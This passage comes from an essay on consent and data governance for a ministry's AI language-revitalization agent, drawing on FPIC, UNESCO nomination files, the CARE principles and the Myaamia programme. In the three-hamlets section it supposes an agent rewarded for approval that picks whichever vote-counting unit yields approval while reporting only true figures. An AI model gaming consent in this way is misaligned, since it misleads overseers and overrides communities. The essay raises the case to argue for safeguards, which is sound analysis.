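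It is less clear whether a community can withdraw consent at will or only for a reason. The Working Group states that peoples may revoke their consent, but elsewhere it ties review to broken conditions, new information or changed circumstances, and calls the agreement binding. A Global Compact guide quoted by the Expert Mechanism allows revocation "in some circumstances". A mining company that has spent a billion dollars on a shaft will want those circumstances to be narrow. The ministry does not have this reason to limit withdrawal, because switching off an agent costs little. It could reasonably let the speakers withdraw at any time and for any reason, with a notice period for staff who would lose their jobs.

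An agreement also needs a rule for when a renewal date passes without a decision. If the agent carries on, the ministry is treating silence as consent. If everything stops, a nursery may close because a storm kept people from the meeting. The speakers could agree beforehand that the human teachers will continue while the agent starts nothing new, which protects the children's lessons without giving the agent open-ended permission.

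Some uses of a recording cannot be undone. The ministry can delete its own copies but not those that strangers have downloaded, and removing the influence of one singer's voice from a trained model is much harder than deleting a file. People should therefore be told, before they agree, which decisions they will be unable to reverse.

### An agent that changes after approval

GCHRAGD's *Interactive Dialogue with the Working Group on the Issue of Human Rights* (2025) records that the Working Group's chair presented a report on how states and businesses buy and deploy AI systems. The 2026 consent guidance does not discuss AI, so one has to work out by analogy how it would apply.

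Suppose the speakers approve the ministry's agent in March, after a good explanation and a successful trial. Among other things, they allow it to write to households and invite people to record. In November the developer replaces the agent's language model with a newer one. The objective and permissions stay the same. The developer has tested the new model but cannot say exactly how it will behave over a winter of conversations with 400 people.

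People can give informed consent to such an agent without knowing every effect in advance. The Expert Mechanism's demand for information on all potential harm can sound as if it requires that knowledge, but such a requirement would rule out consent to any such agent, and to many other things that people reasonably agree to. Patients can give informed consent to a drug trial, although nobody yet knows what the drug will do to them, because the doctors tell them what is uncertain, watch for particular harms, and let them leave. The speakers would likewise need to know what the agent has the power to do, how it behaved in tests and how closely those tests resembled their village, what the developer does not know, and who can stop the agent and how quickly.

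Speakers can usually rely more on a promise about what the agent is able to do than on one about its character. A developer can build the system so that it cannot publish a recording or message a child, and an adviser working for the speakers can check this. Nobody can check in the same way that the agent will never be manipulative. Consent to an unpredictable agent is therefore most credible when it covers a short list of permitted actions, the software enforces that list, and each irreversible action needs a separate decision.

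Even with limits on an agent's actions, consent to the old version may not cover the new one. Models with identical objectives can differ greatly, as the two sibling models in Çağatan and Zhao's boat race did. The agent in the village could change less visibly, by becoming more persuasive. The old model's letters might persuade people to record for three hours a week, which helps the teaching, while the new model's letters persuade them to record for ten, which leaves no time for it. The agent would then do great damage without exceeding its permissions.

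Under the Working Group's rule, a proposer should seek consent again when it plans to change a project's scope or can foresee additional impacts, and new impacts may call for a new process even if nobody foresaw them. This is the right principle because it covers effects as well as plans. For the agent, it suggests agreeing on a measurable limit. In the earlier example, six hours of recording a week does as much for passing on the language as three, and anything above six does less, so the speakers might require the agent to stop and ask before the average passes six. They could set that limit without predicting the new model's behaviour.

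The developer must compare each update with the version that the speakers approved. Suppose instead that the developer needs new consent only when an update raises recording time by more than 10 per cent over the previous version, and that each update raises it by 8 per cent. No update would trigger the rule, but nine would double the average from three hours to six, and sixteen would use up all ten hours. If the developer compared updates with the original three hours, the second would require a new decision because it would bring the total increase to 17 per cent.

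Asking the whole community about every software update would also be a mistake. The Expert Mechanism reports that Indigenous peoples already complain of "consultation fatigue", and tired people tend to approve things without examining them. The speakers could let their own technical adviser approve minor changes and call an assembly only for the rest. The developer should not decide which updates are minor, since it has an incentive to classify them that way. The Expert Mechanism gives Indigenous peoples a major role in establishing whether a measure affects them, and the speakers should have the same role when a new model is proposed. An urgent security fix may have to be installed overnight, but the agent can stop writing to households until the adviser has reviewed the fix.

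## Who can consent for a community

An assembly of the 400 speakers could approve the ministry's agent, appoint an adviser and vote again when the model changes. But someone first has to decide who may attend. The speakers have neighbours who do not know the language, they belong to a nation of 30,000, and some of their cousins moved to the capital years ago. Any of these groups could plausibly call itself the community.

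*Practitioners* carry on the practice and would give up their evenings to teach or be recorded. *Residents* are everyone who lives where the practice happens, including a family that arrived last year and has to put up with the tour buses. *Members* are the people a group counts as its own, by descent or enrolment. Most of the 30,000 have never spoken the language, yet many think of it as theirs. *Recognised authorities*, such as a chief, a council or a mayor, speak for other people, and their authority depends on who recognises them. A chief approved by the ministry may have no standing among the families, who may all consult an old woman who holds no office. The *diaspora* are people who have moved away but kept a tie to the community. They may have more small children than the village does, but they will not have to live with the agent.

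A retired singer in the capital is a practitioner, a member and part of the diaspora, but not a resident, while a shopkeeper from elsewhere may be only a resident. It seems sensible for the people who will bear a decision's consequences to make it, so that singers decide about recording a song, residents about where the coaches park, and the whole nation about licensing its voices to a company. Someone must still work out who bears the consequences, and a ministry short of time will be tempted to do this without consulting anyone else.

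### What UNESCO asks for

The 2003 convention on intangible heritage, reprinted in UNESCO's *Basic Texts of the 2003 Convention* (2018), defines such heritage as the practices, knowledge and skills that communities, groups and sometimes individuals "recognize as part of their cultural heritage". If the lacemakers of a valley do not see their lace as heritage, it does not become heritage because a museum admires it. The UK Government's *2003 UNESCO Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage*, a 2025 response to a public consultation, also concludes that if a community does not recognize something as its heritage, nobody else can decide that it is.

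The convention set up two main lists, one of representative heritage and one of heritage in urgent need of safeguarding. For either list, a state must show that the community took part as widely as possible in the nomination and gave its free, prior and informed consent. States also need the consent of the communities concerned to extend a listing to more people or to reduce it to fewer. (The rule on reducing a listing does not specify whether the people dropped from it must agree, or those who remain, or both.)

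Article 15 refers to those who "create, maintain and transmit" heritage, which suggests practitioners, but the convention never defines a community. In a survey on its plans for a national inventory, the UK Government (2023) noted this gap and quoted UNESCO's guidance that communities have "an open character, not necessarily linked to specific territories". This openness is sensible because it lets people who move away remain members. But it also means that whoever writes the nomination decides who the community is, and only states can submit nominations. A government may be the last body that practitioners would choose to speak for them, as with the *meshrep*, a Uyghur gathering for which China obtained a listing in 2010.

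### Eighty pages and one signature

*A Community Convention?* (Rudolff and Raymond, 2013) examines how states documented consent in the 2011 nominations to the representative list. The Subsidiary Body, a group of experts and state representatives, had assessed 49 files. It complained that the community described often changed from one page to the next, and that it could not tell who the signatories were. It still presented seven files as models for other states, and Rudolff and Raymond closely read the consent sections of those seven.

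| Practice | Evidence of consent in the file |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the jaguar shamans of Yuruparí, Colombia | 80 handwritten pages, with minutes of seven meetings and hundreds of signatures |
| Fado, urban song, Portugal | 263 pages, including 85 signatures from musicians and singers and about 200 pages of letters |
| Pilgrimage to Qoyllurit'i, Peru | Minutes with signatures from each pilgrim organisation, setting out agreed safeguarding measures |
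| Mariachi, Mexico | A prepared form with about fifty signatures from practitioners and people close to the tradition |
| Tsiattista, poetic duelling, Cyprus | Letters from fourteen bodies, among them a dancing school |
| Nijemo Kolo, silent circle dance, Croatia | Letters from three local officials and two heads of cultural associations |
| Ride of the Kings, Czech Republic | Council decisions and letters from four mayors |

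At least three of the seven gave ample proof that practitioners had participated and consented, and at least two did not. Rudolff and Raymond do not say which, but their comments suggest that Colombia, Portugal and Peru gave enough proof, and leave three candidates for those that did not. They wondered, for instance, why dancing clubs were consenting on behalf of poets.

The Colombian and Czech files differ the most. An association of traditional authorities along the Pirá Paraná river prepared the Colombian nomination, so it too came through recognised authorities. But the minutes record what people at the meetings proposed and what worried them, so readers can use the minutes to check the leaders' account. In the Czech file, the mayor of Hluk signed for a town of 4,432 people. The practitioners listed in the file are the young riders, the horse handlers, the women who prepare the costumes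 and the residents whom the riders address in rhyme. None of them had to sign, and the boy who plays the king is between ten and fifteen, so he is too young to vote for the mayor.

The mayor has some claim to consent for the town, because residents who dislike a mayor's decision can elect someone else. Residents also answered surveys and lent old pictures for the nomination, and according to the nomination file, they complain very loudly about public spending. So the people of Hluk may well have been happy with the listing. But mayoral elections are mostly about roads and budgets, and the few people who saddle the horses could be outvoted by thousands.

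The study is limited as evidence about consent itself because Rudolff and Raymond read documents, and the detail in a file doesn't reliably show whether a community was consulted thoroughly or pressured. The result of three in seven also can't be used as an estimate for all 49 files, because the Subsidiary Body had picked these seven as the best, probably for their overall quality. A brief look at the others suggests that the average was no better, since Rudolff and Raymond found rare cases in which a file recommended for listing did not show practitioners' consent at all, even on the most charitable reading.

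### Consent as a required document

A twelve-member Evaluation Body took over assessing nominations in 2015. Skounti (2018), who chaired it in two of its first three years, explains in *Synthesis and Lessons learnt from my term (2015-2017)* that members judge a file solely on its contents, which may have to include proof of consent. Each member reads the file separately, and the group then spends about twenty minutes on it. Members can notice a missing consent letter this way, but they can hardly tell whether people in the community have heard of the person who signed for them.

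A negative assessment may not prevent approval, because a committee of 24 states makes the final decision. In 2016 the committee approved 43 of 50 files, although the Evaluation Body had recommended only 26. In the most extreme reversal, it approved a file that the Body had found failed four criteria. There are normally five criteria, including consent, so consent may well have been among the four.

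States still have to supply evidence of community consent, which Time Machine's *UNESCO Intangible Cultural Heritage* lists among the contents of each 2025 nomination to the urgent list. The committee had 64 files to consider when it met in Xiamen in December 2026, according to AzerNEWS's *UNESCO opens 21st intangible cultural heritage session in China*. Qazinform's *UNESCO adds 60 new elements to Intangible Cultural Heritage List* reports 60 inscriptions, for a total of 903 elements in 161 countries. An approval rate that high could result from well-prepared files or a lenient committee, and the count alone does not show which.

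The United Kingdom's new national inventory consults practitioners more directly. The UK National Commission for UNESCO's *UK Living Heritage Inventory* describes community-led entries that panels check in each of the four nations. For morris dancing, an English folk dance, the Morris Federation told dancers that their national organisations would contact their members in March 2026 as part of seeking community consent. This is clearly better than asking a mayor, though it may miss dancers who belong to no organisation. The UK Government acknowledges that many folk customs grew out of protest against authority and says it will respect communities that choose not to take part. A federation may find it hard to tell whether a group is declining on principle or did not receive the message.

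Files like these rarely show disagreement within a community. *On Reaching a Consensus* (Kuminková, Voľanská and Andrade Pérez, 2025) draws on more than ten years of following the convention. It describes consensus there as working "like a magic word, an incantation", which people at every level invoke when opinions diverge. An AI agent working in villages will encounter these disagreements before anyone has presented them as consensus.

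### Three hamlets

Suppose the agent proposes a plan for three hamlets with 60, 30 and 30 adults. The plan would open a small nursery in each hamlet and publish one online dictionary, with recordings, for all three. In the large hamlet 20 adults approve, and in each of the small ones 18 do. The other adults object.

The plan fails by 56 to 64 if all the adults' votes are counted together, but passes two to one if each hamlet has one vote, because 60 per cent approve in each small hamlet while two-thirds object in the large one. Counting adults treats them all equally, but it lets the large hamlet impose anything on the other two if its members vote together and gain one vote from elsewhere. Counting hamlets protects the small ones, but it would let 32 of the 120 adults, sixteen in each small hamlet, pass a plan that everyone else opposes. Switzerland requires a majority of both voters and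 cantons to amend its constitution, and the plan would fail under that rule.

The agent could also change the result by changing who votes. If twenty people who have moved to the capital take part, fifteen of them in favour, the headcount becomes 71 to 69 for the plan. If the ministry treats the two small hamlets as a single parish, the vote by place is a tie.

An AI agent that chooses whether to count a community's consent by hamlet or by person can determine the result. If the agent is rewarded for obtaining approval, it will choose whichever unit produces approval in each case, and every figure it reports to the ministry will still be true. Accusations of vote manipulation in the Philippines suggest that people already do this without AI.

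The obvious precaution is to have the community choose the unit before anyone knows how people will vote. Rudolff and Raymond describe a general move towards first asking communities how they would prove consent under their own traditions and legal understanding. This helps a great deal where a custom exists. If the hamlets have always settled grazing disputes by one voice per hamlet, the agent should use that rule. Without a custom, the hamlets may disagree about how to count, and they would need another rule to settle that disagreement, and so on. The agent should then report the results under both counts and treat the split as a failure to obtain consent. Waiting puts the language at risk when the youngest speaker is 45, but a contested dictionary is hard to withdraw, and the hamlets can vote again.

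The hamlets may not need to agree on everything, though. The two small ones can open their nurseries even if the large one doesn't. Only the dictionary needs a joint decision, because it would publish everyone's language. An agent that splits its plan into parts that can be decided separately will have to overrule fewer minorities.

### Members who dissent

Sometimes a community's own rules deny people a say in its decisions. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), Julia Martinez, a member of the Pueblo in New Mexico, challenged a 1939 ordinance that gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. Her children with her Navajo husband grew up in the Pueblo and spoke its language, Tewa, but they could not vote there or inherit her home.

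Congress had required tribes to give people the equal protection of their laws, but the US Supreme Court held that Congress had not authorised a suit like this one in federal court, partly because such suits would interfere with tribal self-government. The Court therefore did not decide whether the ordinance was fair. There is good reason for that restraint, because a people that cannot decide who belongs to it has little self-determination. But the ruling left the matter to a community in which the excluded children had no vote.

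A language programme would face this problem at once. If the agent used the membership roll as its list of bearers, it would leave out young, fluent speakers who are not members, the people the programme most needs. But giving them a vote in the Pueblo's decisions would overrule the Pueblo on who belongs. The agent could reasonably leave the collective vote to members, ask non-members for their own consent to anything that involves them, and offer them the same lessons.

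Children raise a similar difficulty. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), Amish parents won the right to end their children's schooling early. The Court weighed the parents' religious freedom against the state's interest in another year or two of education. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part, because only one of the children had testified about her own wishes. He thought the courts should ask the others too, which is possible with teenagers but not with future generations.

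The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) that protecting a culture often means protecting how it distributes power in the home, because much of culture concerns marriage, children and home life. Those who negotiate on a group's behalf tend to be its older men. Okin concluded that group rights may leave women worse off unless women, especially young women, are properly represented in the negotiations.

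Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist, replied in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?* (2001) that cultural groups are associations whose authority rests on their members' willingness to stay. Members must therefore be free to leave, and outsiders may protect that freedom. But he thinks outsiders should not force the group to treat its members as liberals would, because a state with the power to reform minorities is more dangerous than most of the customs it would reform. He argues that members can be free to leave even when leaving is hard.

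Okin answered in *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002) that exit is least available to those who need it most. Girls in many such groups get less schooling, marry earlier and grow up unable to imagine leaving. In the Martinez case, Martinez wanted her children admitted as members. A right to leave would not have helped them, because the ordinance already excluded them.

Okin seems right that the freedom to leave a community is too weak a protection. Kukathas's distrust of outside reformers still applies to the ministry's agent, which is an outsider backed by a government. But the agent can let people leave the programme, which is much easier than leaving the community. A grandmother who dislikes the nursery should be able to keep her grandchild at home without losing a grant. The agent should also keep such refusals private, because in a hamlet of thirty adults the neighbours can make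 life hard for anyone who refuses.

Opting out does not help when one decision covers everybody. Suppose only women sing the wedding songs, and an all-male council agrees to put them online. A woman who refuses to be recorded gains little if her cousin's version is published. UNESCO's convention excludes practices that conflict with human rights instruments, but that does not help her because the songs don't conflict with any. The women who sing them need their own secret vote, under a rule set before the council meets, and the agent should publish nothing unless they agree.

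## The CARE principles for Indigenous data governance

Even if the women who sing the wedding songs vote to publish them, the vote does not settle who will own the recordings, who may sell them or who can take them down. The *CARE principles* (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) address such questions for Indigenous data. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, defines Indigenous data as data, information or knowledge in any format that is about Indigenous Peoples, comes from them or may affect them. Both the songs and a list of households that still speak the language count as Indigenous data.

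### FAIR and CARE

CARE began as a response to open data, the movement to let anyone use research data. Since 2016 researchers have had a standard called FAIR, which says data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A FAIR recording of a song has a catalogue entry, a clear procedure for obtaining the file, a format that other software can read, and a note of its origin and licence. Carroll, Herczog and colleagues (2021) point out in *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures* that a restricted collection can also be FAIR. A museum's recording of a funeral can meet the standard even if the museum made it in 1950 without asking anyone. In *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019), the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, objects that FAIR and similar standards ignore differences in power and the history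 behind the data.

Indigenous and allied researchers drafted CARE at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba et al., 2020) explains that the participants compared mainstream standards, such as FAIR, with Indigenous ones, such as OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), which First Nations in Canada had created in the 1990s. Both kinds dealt with the data themselves, but the Indigenous standards gave more weight to the people the data concern and the purpose the data serve. The participants thought FAIR covered the technical side well enough, so they focused CARE on people and purpose, and they wanted institutions to follow both standards.

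FAIR and CARE can support each other. Tribal databases often follow a community's rules closely but lack the catalogue information that FAIR requires. That information also helps with CARE, because nobody can respect a family's restriction on a recording without knowing which family it came from.

### What the principles require

Each principle has three sub-principles. Under *collective benefit*, institutions must help Indigenous communities use data for their own development, the data should help communities plan and evaluate public services, and communities should share fairly in any value that comes from the data. If the ministry licensed the 400 speakers' voices to a maker of navigation systems, the speakers should share in the fee.

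*Authority to control* gives Indigenous Peoples collective and individual rights to free, prior and informed consent when others collect or use their data. These rights extend to the policies for collecting it. Indigenous Peoples also have a right to obtain the data they need to govern themselves, and to set their own rules for looking after data and sharing it. A ministry that got consent from everyone it recorded but kept the only copy of the recordings would violate this principle.

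*Responsibility* applies to anyone who works with the data. They must build relationships that the community considers respectful, help local people gain the skills and equipment to manage data, and provide resources for data grounded in the community's language and worldview. They must also publish evidence of what they have done and how the community has benefited.

Under *ethics*, outsiders must assess benefits and harms from the community's perspective and must not portray a people in terms of what it lacks. A report that described the 400 speakers only as a population in decline would arguably break this rule. Institutions must also address power imbalances, include community representatives, and consider future uses. Each file's metadata should record where the file came from, its purpose, and any limits on reuse.

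### Consent without control

A dispute among the Lakota people of the northern United States shows that consenting to share knowledge may not secure access to it or control over it. From 2005 the Lakota Language Consortium, led by a non-Native man, worked with elders on a dictionary and teaching materials. It paid the elders for their time in exchange for exclusive rights to publish what they shared, according to Newser's *Language Preservationist Banished by Sioux Elders*, a summary of NBC reporting. Because of those rights, Ray Taken Alive, a schoolteacher, could not get access to his late grandmother's recordings. Members of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe had recorded elders and translated books for the project, but the radio programme *Losing control of language revitalization* (2022) reported that they would have to buy the finished materials. ICT's *Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota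 language materials* later reported that the tribe was going to court.

According to Newser, everyone was pleased with the materials themselves, so an agent scored on dictionaries and textbooks would have done well. An agent scored on consent might have done well too, since the elders had agreed. That consent may have been defective, because perhaps nobody explained what exclusivity meant, and a few elders cannot sign for a whole people. But even if the elders had understood every clause and the tribal council had approved, their grandchildren would still have to buy textbooks in their own language from an outside owner. Under CARE, the arrangement therefore fails on benefit and control regardless of consent.

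Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster and technology organisation belonging to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand, keeps control after it gives permission. It puts every outside partnership under its *Kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. It also accepts such limits on its own work. RNZ (2024), the national public broadcaster, published the conditions under which Te Hiku received archive recordings. Nobody may profit from access to the recordings or reuse them without the parties' agreement, and the parties must review how well Te Hiku's tools handle dialects and old names.

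### Four tests for the ministry's agent

Suppose the 400 speakers agree to some recording. CARE then suggests four tests of what the agent does with the results.

| Principle | Test | What the ministry can measure | What the speakers must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Do the speakers gain more than they put in? | Wages, licence income, lessons that use the recordings, hours of unpaid work | Whether the gains are worth having and fairly shared |
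| Authority to control | Can the speakers obtain, restrict and remove recordings? | Who holds the copyright and the passwords, and how long a removal takes | Which recordings need restrictions, and who may hear them |
| Responsibility | Could the speakers run the archive if the agent stopped tomorrow? | Trained local staff, working equipment, published accounts of use | Whether the agent and the ministry treat them with respect |
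| Ethics | Did the speakers' own values decide what counts as harm? | Whether each file records its origin, purpose and limits | Whether a particular use does harm |

Control is the easiest of these to check. The speakers' technical adviser could pick twenty recordings at random, ask the agent to remove them, and check a week later whether any copies are still online. Harm is much harder to check. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), on auditing AI with teachers in Hawaiʻi, notes that audits often miss harms when the auditors lack the cultural knowledge to recognise them. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) describes a project in which a university ethics board and Google's privacy and legal teams reviewed the consent forms, but the project assigned Indigenous research assistants to screen the recordings and erase sensitive material, such as stories of trauma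 or of specific people, before sharing the rest.

Screening also takes a lot of work. If an agent collected 200,000 hours of speech a year, about 133 people would each have to listen for 1,500 hours to hear all of it once. Only speakers could do this properly, so a third of them would be checking the archive full-time. Gupta, Martindale and colleagues observe in *The CARE Principles and the Reuse, Sharing, and Curation of Indigenous Data* that Indigenous communities often bear the hidden costs and labour of data work in Canadian archaeology. The benefit test should therefore subtract the speakers' unpaid hours, and the agent should record no more than they are willing to check.

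The ministry should set a separate pass mark for each of the four tests rather than average the results. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2020 that data governance must address the full set of principles. With averaging, an agent that scored 0.9 on three tests and zero on control would get 0.675 and beat an agent that scored 0.65 on all four, even though its speakers would have no say over their own recordings.

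None of the four tests covers teaching, because CARE is a standard for data and a child can learn the language from her grandmother without producing any. The ministry would have to judge the teaching by the language programme's own criteria.

### Refusing a project that would help

Suppose a company offers to build children a speaking tutor for free if it can train the system on the speakers' recordings and own the result. The ministry expects the tutor to help, but the speakers refuse. The principle of collective benefit seems to favour accepting the offer, though authority to control protects the speakers' right to refuse it.

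Peter-Lucas Jones, chief executive of Te Hiku Media, told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that generative AI can "absolutely assist" in reviving Indigenous languages, but he was concerned that a non-Māori organisation was releasing a speech model. Te Hiku has rejected corporate offers to buy its recordings, according to *IKTRACE* (2026), a paper on detecting Indigenous knowledge in academic writing.

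Authority should prevail in such cases. One reason is that the ethics principle makes the community's perspective the one from which to assess benefit and harm, and the claim that a project would benefit people depends on values as well as facts. Suppose everyone agrees that the tutor has an 80 per cent chance of producing 40 more fluent children, and a 20 per cent chance of producing none and leading the company to sell imitations of dead singers' voices. If the ministry considers the imitations as bad as losing 50 speakers, the project has an expected value of

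$$0.8 \times 40 - 0.2 \times 50 = 22.$$

If the speakers consider the imitations as bad as losing 200 speakers, the value is −8. The project is worth accepting only if the imitations are less bad than losing 160 speakers, and technical expertise cannot settle whether they are.

Another reason to respect a refusal is that the speakers can reverse it next year, but if they accept, they cannot take back a model that the company owns. This reason is weaker when a language has so little time left.

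The speakers might even agree that the tutor would probably help, by their own values, but refuse it because they dislike the company. Then collective benefit and authority to control really do conflict. CARE doesn't rank its principles, but authority should still prevail. Outsiders nearly always expect their projects to help, so a right to refuse would offer little protection if expected benefits could override it.

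The expected benefit still affects what the agent should do after a refusal. Besides warning the speakers what they may lose, it should ask whether other terms would change their answer, such as a model that they own and that learns only from stories they have already broadcast. It should also check whether those who refused have a conflict of interest. Te Hiku develops Māori speech tools itself, and the commentator Karaitiana Taiuru, who praises its work, noted its conflict of interest in speaking out about the company Lionbridge. If a council that sells its own dictionary turned down a rival's offer on behalf of all the speakers, the agent could reasonably ask for the offer to go to the speakers themselves.

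### Adoption in name

Institutions can endorse CARE without changing much. A researcher can usually check alone whether a dataset is FAIR, but has to talk to people to check whether it meets CARE. In 2021 Carroll and colleagues wrote that no process existed for assessing whether a project met the principles, and cautioned against applying CARE in other fields before its criteria were ready. They thought a *maturity model*, a set of criteria for grading an organisation's progress, could be finished by 2022. The model's developers were still asking for feedback on the criteria in October 2025, according to *The CARE Data Maturity model in practice* (2025), the programme for a SciDataCon session. The programme describes growing endorsement by universities and governments, but one of its abstracts calls the principles "underutilised".

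A related worry is that institutions will adopt only part of CARE. In 2020 Carroll and colleagues counted the Open Data Charter, a 2015 set of principles for government data, among the early adopters of CARE. The Charter's principles reflected all of FAIR but directly addressed only one of the CARE principles, collective benefit. An institution that promises benefits but keeps control omits the principle that would require it to give up the most.

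The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's best reply is to direct institutions to local rules, as it did in *CARE Directs Us Home*, a communiqué by Taitingfong, Carroll and colleagues (2025). The communiqué treats CARE as a minimum standard for all Indigenous data, including data that institutions already hold. Where a people has its own rules, those take priority, so that each institution is accountable to specific rights holders. Communities without such rules can use CARE and the maturity model to tell outsiders what they expect.

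This is a better answer than a checklist alone because an institution can satisfy a general principle on paper with a paragraph in its annual report. But if the speakers have a rule that nobody may play a dead person's voice for a year, the family will notice if the agent breaks it.

The communiqué does not specify what should happen when local rules fall below the minimum. For example, a council's rules might let it sell recordings without asking the singers, even though CARE gives individuals a right to consent. It seems best to let local rules add to the minimum or replace its procedures, but not remove a singer's right to refuse.

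The Expert Mechanism takes a similar position in its 2025 draft study. It calls the right to data a fundamental human right and an expression of self-determination. It distinguishes Indigenous data *sovereignty*, which only Indigenous Peoples can realise, from Indigenous data *governance*, which governments and companies can also put into practice. In the attached advice, it tells states, companies and civil society to implement local frameworks where they exist and to use CARE as a baseline elsewhere. It also calls for laws that protect data sovereignty and for archives that Indigenous Peoples run. It accepts in the study that AI can help preserve languages, given Indigenous consent and governance, but warns that digitisation can erode cultural practices by turning them into products.

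The study also contains evidence for the critics. Māori experts designed a data governance model for New Zealand's whole public service, but government agencies have made limited use of it, and outsiders still control much Māori data. In India, a programme to digitise land records dispossessed Indigenous Adivasi communities because it did not account for collective ownership. A song archive that allows only one owner per song could cause a similar problem.

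The CARE principles are not binding, so their effect depends largely on what a community can do when an institution ignores them. *IKTRACE* reports that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project in Canada demanded the deletion of data taken for AI without permission, but by then the data had already been copied. If the 400 speakers keep the archive on their own server and hold the passwords, the agent has to ask them before each new use.

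## Community-led revitalization and its own measures of success

Even if the 400 speakers hold the passwords to their archive, they still have to decide what they want it for. Archives come from *documentation*, which means making records such as recordings, grammars and dictionaries. *Revitalization* usually means getting more people to speak a language. Wesley Leonard, a linguist and citizen of the Miami Tribe of Oklahoma, argues for a broader approach called *reclamation*. In *Producing language reclamation by decolonising ‘language’* (2017), he explains that a community reclaims its language by claiming the right to speak it and setting its own goals "in response to community needs and perspectives".

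The same dictionary can serve documentation, revitalization, and reclamation. The linguist who compiles it is documenting the language, and a teacher who uses it to produce fluent speakers is revitalizing it. If families decide to bless a meal or name a child in the language and ask for a dictionary to help, it is part of reclamation. Fluency can also be a goal of reclamation, but the community has to choose it. Leonard also wants the work to start from the reasons people stopped speaking the language. For example, a community whose schools punished children for using it may need something other than more textbooks.

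### Counting speakers

Speaker counts, endangerment scales and hours of recording let outsiders compare languages, which a ministry has to do when it can fund only three of thirty applications. UNESCO's 2003 scale of how well a language is passed between generations, for instance, runs from 5, where people of all ages speak the language, to 0, where nobody does.

In a 2019 article for Anthropology News, Leonard objects that counts of a language's speakers tend to include only fluent people who learned it as children. If a language had no such speakers, a programme that taught 300 adults to hold a conversation in it would leave the count at zero. Linguists classed his tribe's language, myaamia, as extinct, and some continued to do so after children had begun speaking it at home. In *Eradicating the e-Word*, Leonard reports that some Miami people find the label "extinct" so demeaning that they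 avoid saying it.

Communities may also want things that counting speakers doesn't measure. At a 2011 workshop in Washington, DC, where Indigenous researchers learned to use archives of their languages, the group discussed what "language" meant. The Indigenous participants talked about daily communication, spirituality, power and who they were as a people. According to Leonard, none of them mentioned grammar or mental structures, which many linguists would have put first.

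He later interviewed a woman, identified as D, whose tribe's heritage language is a variety of Paiute. Her tribe's lessons covered body parts and colours, followed by games of Paiute Bingo. She felt that the programme still hadn't got it right after more than twenty years. She valued a trip into the hills with her aunt to make a rabbit-skin blanket, where the place names, the prayers for the rabbit and the skinning were all in Paiute. An AI agent scored on words learned per hour would choose bingo over a trip like this.

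Leonard picked his interviews to illustrate themes he already thought important, and D acknowledged that others in her community probably see language differently. The interviews are good evidence that a community's aims can differ from a linguist's, but they cannot show how often this happens.

### Myaamia

The Miami people's homelands are in Indiana and Ohio. The US government twice forced part of the community to move, and by the 1960s almost nobody used their language, myaamia. Surviving records of it span nearly 270 years. The linguist David Costa used them to analyse the language in a 1994 dissertation, and Daryl Baldwin, a tribal citizen, learned it from documents and made it a home language for his four children. Baldwin told The World (2016) that the revival took off when Costa's reconstruction came together with Baldwin's own interest in learning at home and Julie Olds's wish to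 bring the language back to the community.

The Tribe's leaders sent Baldwin to work at Miami University in Ohio, which now houses the Myaamia Center, a research centre. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, the university shares the cost, but the Tribe directs the centre. When the leaders wanted to know whether the revitalization effort was working, they asked the centre to find out. *A community-driven approach to assessing language and cultural revitalization*, by Shea, Mosley-Howard and Hirata-Edds, describes what the centre's researchers did.

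They wrote the purpose in Myaamia before translating it into English. In the English version, the Miami are picking up some of the threads of their knowledge so that they will always remain together. Academics from outside the Tribe then drafted four research questions, which the centre's staff translated into Myaamia and back into English. One draft question was how far language and cultural education improves academic attainment. After translation, it became "How does reflecting on our ways of knowing cause us to be wise?" A graduation rate might answer the draft question, but it is only a small part of an answer to the translated one.

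The team decided not to test proficiency yet. They expect people to become more fluent as the effort matures, but for now they treat the language mainly as a way to connect a scattered people. So they looked at schooling, identity, attendance at tribal events and what students later did for the Tribe.

Before a course on Miami heritage began in 2003, 56 per cent of the university's Miami students graduated within six years. By 2021 the figure for students in the programme was 92 per cent, against 82 per cent for the university's other students. This is a before-and-after comparison, not a trial, and the statistical analysis adds less than it seems to. Shea and colleagues report that their model, which also included entrance test scores, classified 80.5 per cent of students correctly, but it did so by predicting that every student would graduate. They also compared students from before 2003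 with those who had completed the programme, including a final-year project. Students who get that far would probably graduate anyway. The rise from 56 to 92 per cent is large enough that the programme probably helped, but it is hard to say by how much.

Between 2012 and 2022, 53 former students worked as counsellors at the Tribe's summer camps and 65 chose a final-year project that met a tribal need. One former student was teaching the language to the Tribe. These results would be poor for a decade's work if the goal were to produce language teachers, but they look much better for a people who want to remain together.

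The team obtained consent from each participant and from the Tribe's leaders, and the university's ethics board wanted evidence that the leaders were not coercing anyone into taking part.

### Wôpanâak

Wôpanâak, the language of the Wampanoag people of Massachusetts, had no fluent speakers for at least a century. The Saturday Evening Post's *Bringing a Language Back from the Dead* (2025) recounts that in the early 1990s Jessie Little Doe Baird, of the Mashpee Wampanoag Tribe, had visions on three successive nights of people speaking a language she did not recognise. According to Cultural Survival's *Awakening a Sleeping Language on Cape Cod*, her ancestors told her to "ask Wampanoag people if they would like language home again". She began the project in 1993 by meeting elders, leaders and other community members to ask them, and they could have said no.

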